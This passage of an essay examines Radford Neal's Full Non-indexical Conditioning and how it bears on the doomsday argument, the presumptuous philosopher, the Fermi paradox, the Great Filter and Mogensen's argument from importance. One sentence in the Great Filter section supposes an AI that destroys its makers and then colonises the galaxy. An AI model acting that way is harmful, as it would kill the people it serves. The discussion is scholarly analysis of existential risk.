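The first factor is Neal's, and the second restores the whole shift. To explain the selection, Brewer and colleagues imagine a professor who writes a program that analyses its user's memories. The professor can't predict which of the N observers will be the user, so each has a probability of 1/N. That is reasonable for the professor, who learns something when a particular user appears, but you were never in the professor's position. Brewer and colleagues themselves find it somewhat strange to imagine not yet knowing your own memories. Bostrom has a similar difficulty describing a doomsday sceptic who doesn't know their own birth rank.

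Brewer and colleagues also maintain that the choice of reference class makes no real difference if the class is large enough for the question. Sampling from the whole genus *Homo* instead of *Homo sapiens* changes the likelihood by a factor equal to our species' share of the genus, which they treat as a constant. But when Neal adds apes and extinct relatives to the class, our species' share varies with the length of the future. It is a tenth if the future is short and 99 per cent if it is long, so the shift becomes about ten times smaller. Brewer and colleagues do allow that the share matters when the question is about our own species, which is the case in the doomsday argument.

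### Universes large enough to contain your duplicate

Neal acknowledges that his refutation has no force if FNC leads to insurmountable problems elsewhere. Bostrom wants SSA mainly because we seem to need it to learn from observation at all. In a large enough universe, someone makes every possible observation, if only because their instruments fail or because a brain with false memories condenses by chance from a cloud of gas. So the fact that *someone* obtained a certain reading is no evidence about anything. Under SSA, you can treat your own reading as a random one, which is probably roughly correct because most readings are.

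Neal agrees that there are probably many badly misled observers even in the part of the universe we can see. He puts the chance that a scientific observation is wrong at at least one in a billion, and thinks there may well be more than a billion inhabited planets. But under FNC, your evidence is that someone with all your other memories got the reading you got. Such a person is much more likely to exist if the reading is correct. You can therefore trust your observations without SSA, unless the universe is so large that people with your other memories have got every possible reading.

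Neal estimates how large the universe would have to be for it to be likely to contain a duplicate of you. He assumes that life is common and everywhere resembles life on Earth, and that each of the 10¹¹ neurons in a human brain stores just one bit. This gives about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. Genetic differences multiply this by only about 10^180,000, which is negligible by comparison. Even if all 10²² stars in the observable universe had a planet with 10¹⁰ inhabitants, replaced over 10¹⁰ generations, there would be only 10⁴² observers. The universe would therefore have to be about 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can see.

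Some cosmologists think that the universe is infinite, which is usually taken to follow from the theory of inflation, on which the early universe expanded enormously. Someone with your memories would then be certain to exist whatever else was true, so FNC would leave every probability at its prior. For now, Neal advises ignoring infinity, as everyone does in everyday life. He points out that an infinite universe also causes trouble for ethics, because it is unclear why we should strive for a good outcome here if every outcome happens somewhere. He also doubts that questions about our own neighbourhood could depend crucially on whether the universe is infinite or only unimaginably vast. Even an immortal who received news from ever more distant regions would keep gaining memories, and each addition would hugely increase the size of universe needed for a duplicate.

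Neal later restated this view in a comment beneath the forum post *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*. He wrote that physicists in 1850 probably knew of some puzzles about light but correctly expected that solving them wouldn't change predictions of when a bridge would collapse. He thinks the size of the universe is likewise probably irrelevant to Sleeping Beauty and the doomsday argument. The comparison makes FNC look a little better supported than it is, since the physicists could test their theory on bridges.

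Tomasik thinks Neal gives no good reason to believe the universe is small enough, and he notes that FNC itself favours universes large enough to cause the problem. He suggests treating yourself as equally likely to be any of the observers you can't distinguish from yourself. This can tell you where you probably are within a given multiverse, but not which multiverse exists. In a February 2015 update, he called most of this reasoning partly confused, and recommended thinking of yourself as all your copies at once and relying on ordinary prior probabilities.

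Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) make a similar criticism of James Hartle and Mark Srednicki in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*. Hartle and Srednicki had argued that all we know from a measurement is that our data exist at least once. Suppose one urn contains two white balls and eight black, and another contains eight white and two black. If you draw a white ball from an urn chosen at random, the odds should be four to one that it is the second urn. But if you use only the fact that your urn contains at least one white ball, you learn nothing about which urn you have, because both contain one. Azhar and colleagues instead weight each universe that a theory allows by the number of observers in it, at particular instants, who have exactly your beliefs and memories.

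### Copies that acquire different memories

Stuart Armstrong raises a different problem in the forum post *Anthropics*. Suppose there is either one copy of you or, with equal probability, a thousand identical copies who never communicate. At first all the copies have the same memories, so someone with your memories exists in either case and the odds under FNC are even. Each copy then sees its own sequence of 100 random bits. Some copy is about a thousand times more likely to see the sequence you saw if there are a thousand copies, so under FNC you should favour a thousand copies by about 1,000 to 1.

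You would have reached these odds whichever sequence you saw, and you could have known that beforehand. It is strange to have even odds today if you are certain that tomorrow's evidence will properly change them to 1,000 to 1. Forgetting can have the opposite effect. If every copy forgot all but one bit, the chance that someone remembers the same bit as you would be 1/2 with one copy and almost 1 with a thousand, so the odds would fall to 2 to 1. A reader replied that this was just the Sleeping Beauty problem, but in Armstrong's first case nobody loses memories and no copying takes place after the start.

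This problem arises for the same reason as the one in a very large universe. FNC agrees with ordinary reasoning only if your memories make you unique, and Armstrong's copies start with memories that don't make them unique.

### Whether the doomsday shift comes back

Neither Tomasik nor Armstrong applies his objection to the doomsday argument. The inference below, drawn from their premises, suggests that neither objection restores the shift.

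If the universe is so large that someone with your memories is practically certain to exist whether humanity dies out soon or colonises the galaxy, the likelihood of your memories is about 1 on both hypotheses, and the odds between them don't change. FNC fails in this case by leaving every probability unchanged, so it can't produce the doomsday shift.

A rule that never lets you learn anything needs replacing, so this isn't much of a defence. But the replacement needn't bring back the shift. One could count duplicates, as Azhar and colleagues do. Your duplicates all remember being born at about rank r, and a longer future for humanity adds only people with different memories. Or one could return to SSA with a reference class. Neal notes that, to deal with misleading observations, the class needs to be only slightly larger than the set of observers with exactly your memories. Such a class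 can leave out the galactic colonists. The shift returns only if you include them, and you don't need to include them to learn from experiments.

The doomsday argument also requires hypotheses that differ in the number of people born later, who could not have come to have your memories, whereas Armstrong's hypotheses differ in the number of copies of you, who all might have. And where his effect occurs, it favours the larger number, while the doomsday argument favours the smaller. The chance that at least one of many copies has a particular memory is never lower than the chance that a single copy has it. Gaining and losing memories can therefore move you towards the larger number of copies and back to even odds, but never past even odds towards the smaller number.

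## The preference for many observers and the remaining evidence about extinction

SIA and FNC both cancel the doomsday shift, but they also favour theories on which the universe contains many observers. Bostrom objects to this preference with the story of the presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's version, two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well. Theory A implies about ten trillion intelligent species and theory B only about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that A is a trillion times more likely than B. If an experiment then seems to refute A, the philosopher still favours A, because the chance of fraud or incompetence in the laboratory is surely greater than one in a trillion.

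FNC gives the same odds. If each observer has the same tiny chance of having your memories, a trillion times more observers make it a trillion times more likely that somebody has them. SIA favours an infinite universe infinitely, but FNC's preference has a limit, because making a universe larger doesn't help once it is almost certain to contain someone with your memories. Neal estimates that this limit is at odds of at least 10^30,000,000,000 to 1, which is too high to make much practical difference.

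Neal's reply depends on why theory A has more observers. Bostrom and Ćirković describe one case in which the theories differ on the size of the universe and another in which they differ on how densely observers occur, and they treat the two alike. Neal thinks the philosopher may well be right in the density case.

### Theories that differ in density

His example is Marochnik's 1983 theory that earth-like planets can form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, where a star's orbit nearly keeps pace with the spiral arms. Suppose a tenth of the galaxy's stars lie in this region, and the only rival theory allows earth-like planets everywhere. If the theories start out equally plausible, your existence lowers the odds on Marochnik's theory to 1 to 10 under FNC, because the rival provides ten times as many planets that might have produced you. Astronomers then find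 that the sun is in this region. This was certain under Marochnik's theory and had a one in ten chance under the rival, so the odds return to even. Under SSA alone, with all intelligent observers in the reference class, your existence leaves the odds even and the astronomers' finding raises them to 10 to 1 in favour of Marochnik's theory.

To decide between these answers, Neal again uses companion observers. He imagines that about a dozen intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, including the sun. When the sun's inhabitants discover us, they should count our existence as evidence against Marochnik's theory, since on that theory only one star in ten could have a planet like ours. When they learn where the sun is, they should go back to even odds. Neal compares them to someone who finds a certain species of fish in an acidic lake and can't tell from this whether the species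 lives only in acidic lakes or in all lakes.

A supporter of SSA alone can make the star-beings agree with us by putting everyone in one reference class. But the star-beings must then favour Marochnik's theory by 10 to 1 before they have observed anything, because being a star-being is less surprising if planets have few inhabitants. This is doomsday reasoning, so someone who rejects the doomsday argument has no reason to adopt it here. The result also depends on how many star-beings there are. With trillions in each star, SSA alone would lead to even odds instead of 10 to 1, although their number has nothing to do with where planets form.

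The probabilities in FNC can express your ignorance, and need not describe any random process. This is a reply to the doubt that a planet in a distant part of the galaxy, with different stars in its night sky, could have produced someone with your memories. Neal compares the question to guessing from photographs whether a house is in India or Canada. An expert on architecture could tell, but if you can't, then as far as you know the house might be in either country.

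A factor of ten is easy to accept, but Neal admits that a larger one can be more troubling. In his example, you use Newton's theory of gravity to calculate that the galaxy has about a thousand earth-like planets, then redo the calculation with Einstein's theory and get a billion. Allowing for the chance of a mistake, you think the two answers equally likely. Under FNC you should favour the second by a million to one before checking your working. Neal replies that many other things could also have made your existence more likely, such as life starting more easily on each planet. If there is a limit to how densely intelligent species can occur, these possibilities are competing explanations, and none of them is favoured by the whole factor of a million. Such a limit exists if species can interfere with one another, as his model of extraterrestrials assumes.

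### Theories that differ in size

Suppose theory A implies 10²⁴ galaxies and theory B 10¹², with observers equally dense in both. FNC favours A by a trillion to one. Consulting companions would not help, because they would reach the same conclusion and find it just as hard to believe. Ken Olum, who defended SIA, suggested giving each theory a prior in inverse proportion to the size of its universe, which would cancel the preference. Neal finds this contrived but thinks it rightly raises the question of where such priors come from. You can base a prior about where eels spawn on what you know about other fish and ocean currents, but you have no comparable knowledge about whether space is shaped like a sphere or like a torus with a trillion times the volume. A supporter of theory B could also remove A's advantage by adding a trillion separate universes similar to ours to the theory, which would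 not change any prediction about what we observe.

Neal concludes that there are no clear grounds for rejecting FNC here. This defence is weaker than the one he gives for density. In the story, the two theories are assumed to start out equally plausible, and he replies that we don't know how to judge whether they are. He may be right, and he knows of no actual pair of theories that predict universes of different finite sizes. But if physicists ever had such a pair and good reason to give them similar priors, FNC would still imply that the experiment isn't worth doing.

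SSA alone is just as presumptuous in other circumstances. Suppose the extra observers in a larger universe all live under green skies. Before you see the sky, SSA alone leaves the odds even, while FNC favours the larger universe by a trillion to one. Once you see that your sky is blue, FNC returns to even odds, but SSA alone favours the smaller universe by a trillion to one. SSA alone even implies that if heads on a future toss of a fair coin will lead to the creation of a million times more people, you should be nearly certain the coin will land tails.

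Extreme confidence therefore can't be a reason to prefer SSA alone. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) goes further and argues that any view other than SIA must accept the doomsday argument. It is unclear whether FNC is an exception, because it is a different rule but agrees with SIA as long as your memories are unique.

### What your birth rank tells you

If these objections to FNC fail, you can infer from your birth rank r only that the total number of humans, N, is at least r. This is ordinary evidence, and it can favour one theory over another. If one theory of the hazards gave humanity an even chance of getting this far and another made it certain, our survival favours the safer theory by two to one. But it can't help us choose between theories that differ only about the next thousand years.

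So your estimate of the future risk stays where the other evidence put it, which may be high. Neal would have you consider, among other things, how likely a species that evolved to be competitive is to destroy itself once it has the technology. Bostrom gives the same advice about priors in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, telling both supporters and opponents to start from their best guess about "known hazards and dangers as yet unimagined".

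### Why we see no extraterrestrials

Neal does think that seeing no sign of extraterrestrials should make us more pessimistic. A species that spread at one per cent of the speed of light could reach most of the galaxy in about 10 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. If intelligent species are common, some should have come here by now. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox.

FNC seems at first to make it worse, because it favours theories on which intelligent life arises easily. But your memories include never having encountered aliens. If a species had colonised the Earth before humans evolved, or had made itself known to us, nobody would have your memories. Neal builds a simple model of this trade-off, using the following quantities:

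- **p** is the tiny probability that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes. It is higher if planets form easily, life starts easily and intelligence evolves easily.
- **M(w)** is the relative density of intelligent species at a point w in space and time. The probability that a species at our level arises in a small region of size dw around that point is p·M(w)·dw.
- **f·A(w)** is the probability that a species arising at w would prevent anyone from having your memories. A(w) is a known function, equal to zero wherever a signal could not have reached us. The multiplier f is unknown, and is larger if technological civilisations last, can travel between stars and want to.
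- **V** is the total of A(w)·M(w) over all of space and time, or ∫A(w)M(w)dw. It measures how much opportunity other species have had to interfere.

The expected number of interfering species is then fpV. If they arise more or less independently, the probability that there are none is exp(−fpV), so

P(someone with your memories exists) = p·exp(−fpV).

For a given f, this probability rises with p at first, then falls as interference becomes likely. It is highest when p = 1/(fV). The expected number of interfering species, fpV, is then one, and the chance of seeing none is about 37 per cent, so an empty sky would not be very surprising.

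The multiplier f appears only in the exponent, so lowering it always makes your existence more likely. Conditioning on your memories therefore shifts your beliefs towards a lower f. This is bad news, because one possible reason for a low f is that technological civilisations usually destroy themselves.

Neal gives p and f broad priors and tracks one factor in each. The factor in p might be the chance that multi-celled life evolves from single-celled life, and the factor in f might be the chance that a technological civilisation avoids destroying itself. Each factor has a prior mean of 0.111, with a 95 per cent range from 0.041 to 0.247.

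| V | Mean of the factor in p | Mean of the factor in f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.089 |

When V is 0, species can't interfere with each other, and FNC raises the factor in p just as the presumptuous philosopher would. By the time V reaches 10, this effect has disappeared and the factor in f has fallen by about a fifth. If that factor is the chance of avoiding self-destruction, the risk of self-destruction has risen from about 89 to 91 per cent. The 89 per cent is only illustrative, and the change is small compared with the thousandfold shift in the doomsday argument.

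The change is mild partly because Neal treats this factor as fairly well known. It contributes only about 7 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of f, so it accounts for only that share of the logarithm's fall. His numbers imply that the typical value of f itself drops roughly twentyfold when V is 10. If most of your uncertainty about f is about whether civilisations survive, the outlook for survival is much worse than the table shows.

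### Is this another doomsday argument?

Neal says that his analysis has a "doomsday" aspect, and one could object that he has merely replaced one doomsday argument with another. If FNC favours a galaxy full of civilisations and we see none, then almost none of them can ever expand, perhaps fewer than one in 10¹². But Neal points out that this pessimism comes from our not having seen other civilisations, and that astronomers could overturn it by finding one. It also doesn't increase with the number of people who would live if we colonised the galaxy.

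Neal adds that FNC is unlikely to produce pessimism as extreme as the original argument's, but his formula can still strongly favour low values of f. If we know so little about p that we consider every order of magnitude equally likely over a very wide range, adding up p·exp(−fpV) over that range gives about 1/(fV). The probability of each value of f is then proportional to its prior divided by f. If one theory makes f a thousand times smaller than another does, the odds shift towards it by a factor of a thousand. Neal avoids so large a shift only because his prior makes very low values of f improbable.

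The objection is therefore right about how large the shift could be, but a low f need not mean extinction. Interstellar travel may be too difficult, or most civilisations may prefer to stay at home. They may also be unwilling to destroy the habitats of other species, which would be good news.

In Neal's model, f·A(w) is a probability but f alone is not, so f can exceed 1. You can multiply f by any number and divide A(w) by the same number without changing anything. Neal says that the scale of f is arbitrary for this reason, and that the size of p is of little interest because it depends on how detailed your memories are. He can therefore set the average of log(p) + log(f) to zero, even though this would make f astronomically large if your memories hold 10¹¹ bits and p is something like 2 to the power of minus 10¹¹. With his choice of units, V is the number of interfering species you would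 expect if p and f both had their middle prior values.

### The Great Filter

Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion using SIA. *SIA doomsday* (Grace 2010) builds on Robin Hanson's idea of a Great Filter, meaning whatever prevents nearly all dead matter from giving rise to a civilisation that colonises its galaxy. The filter may be behind us, for example if life hardly ever starts, or it may be ahead, and Grace argues that it is probably ahead. Suppose only one planet in a million ever produces a colonising civilisation. If the whole filter is behind us, one planet in a million reaches our stage, whereas every planet does if it is all ahead. The second case has a million times more people in our position, so SIA favours it by a million to one.

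Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares three principles and finds that two of them reliably imply that we have underestimated the risk of extinction. Under the third, SSA, the result depends on the assumptions. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace credits Neal with showing much the same under FNC. Hanson was persuaded, and wrote in *Very Bad News* that he was drastically increasing his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve refuges.

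Stuart Armstrong at first agreed with Grace too, but changed his mind in *SIA won't doom you*. He objects that we know roughly how old the galaxy is, so only civilisations that reach our stage at about the same time as us should count. He also shows that the result depends on the prior. In one example, four worlds are equally likely. Two have an early filter and two a late one, and in each pair one world has twice as many civilisations like ours as the other. SIA makes the more populous world in each pair more likely, but the chance of a late filter stays at one half. With another prior, SIA raises the chance of an early filter from 10 to about 12 per cent.

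Grace replies in the comments that this works only because Armstrong gives the worlds with early filters more planets. Among worlds of the same size, SIA still favours a late filter. I think Grace's argument is stronger, since there is no obvious reason why a larger world should have an earlier filter. The point about time doesn't count against Neal's model, because M(w) and A(w) already allow for when and where each species arises. Armstrong himself expects SIA to increase the risk slightly.

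*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* finds a balance much like Neal's. SIA raises the estimated frequency of civilisations to roughly the highest value that doesn't make it too unlikely that we would have seen no others.

Only some disasters could act as the filter. A commenter on Grace's post points out that AI should count for less than other risks as a candidate. An AI that destroyed its makers might go on to colonise the galaxy, so it wouldn't explain why we see no sign of colonisation.

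One can also accept SIA and avoid Grace's conclusion. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* points out that a civilisation that colonised its galaxy could run computer simulations containing far more people in our apparent position than all the planets could hold. SIA would then favour our being in such a simulation. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* likewise finds that SIA doesn't imply doom when the model includes simulations. Neal allows that FNC might favour them as well. But this replaces a surprising belief about extinction with the even more surprising belief that we are in a simulation, and whoever runs the simulation could still switch it off.

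### The argument from our importance

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks the original doomsday argument fails but a similar one succeeds. In *Doomsday rings twice*, he replaces your birth rank with your importance, which he measures by the largest expected difference you could make to the value of human history. Many writers believe we live in a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet spread to other planets. If we get through it, our descendants may be safe for a very long time, and none of them will make choices that matter as much as ours.

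Suppose 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and that the total number of humans will be 100 billion if we fail and 100 trillion if we succeed. Under SSA, you had one chance in ten of being among the most important people if we fail, but one in 10,000 if we succeed. If you were 95 per cent confident that we would succeed, learning that you are one of these people should reduce your confidence to about 1.9 per cent.

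Mogensen rejects the original argument because of what you know before you learn your birth rank. You know that you are here now, in a place that only you occupy whether humanity's future is short or long. Under SSA, you are less likely to be the person in this place if there are more people in total, and this cancels the advantage that SIA gives to a long future. Your being here now also implies that you were born before anyone who will exist only if the future is long, so learning your birth rank adds nothing. But your importance doesn't follow from your being here now, so Mogensen counts it as new evidence for an early end, which SIA can no longer offset.

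Neal's reply also applies to this argument. The same 10 billion people live through the time of perils under both hypotheses, and nobody born later could have your memories, so FNC leaves the odds unchanged. The people of the time of perils are another group of known size that you belong to, like Neal's billion people born between the invention of nuclear weapons and the first Moon landing.

Someone who combines SSA with SIA can also resist Mogensen's argument. If "here" means only wherever you happen to be, you were certain to be here, so this fact favours neither future. SIA's support for the long future can then still cancel the evidence from your importance. If "here" means a particular place on Earth during the time of perils, the person in that place is equally important on both hypotheses, so learning of your importance adds no evidence. Mogensen is right that you can know you are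 here now without knowing that you live in the time of perils, but this doesn't explain how the same fact could both cancel SIA's support for the long future and leave your importance as new evidence.

Mogensen leans towards concluding that we have almost no influence over the long-run future, and so aren't unusually important, rather than simply accepting that the end is near. Under FNC, the number of people who may live after us doesn't support either conclusion.
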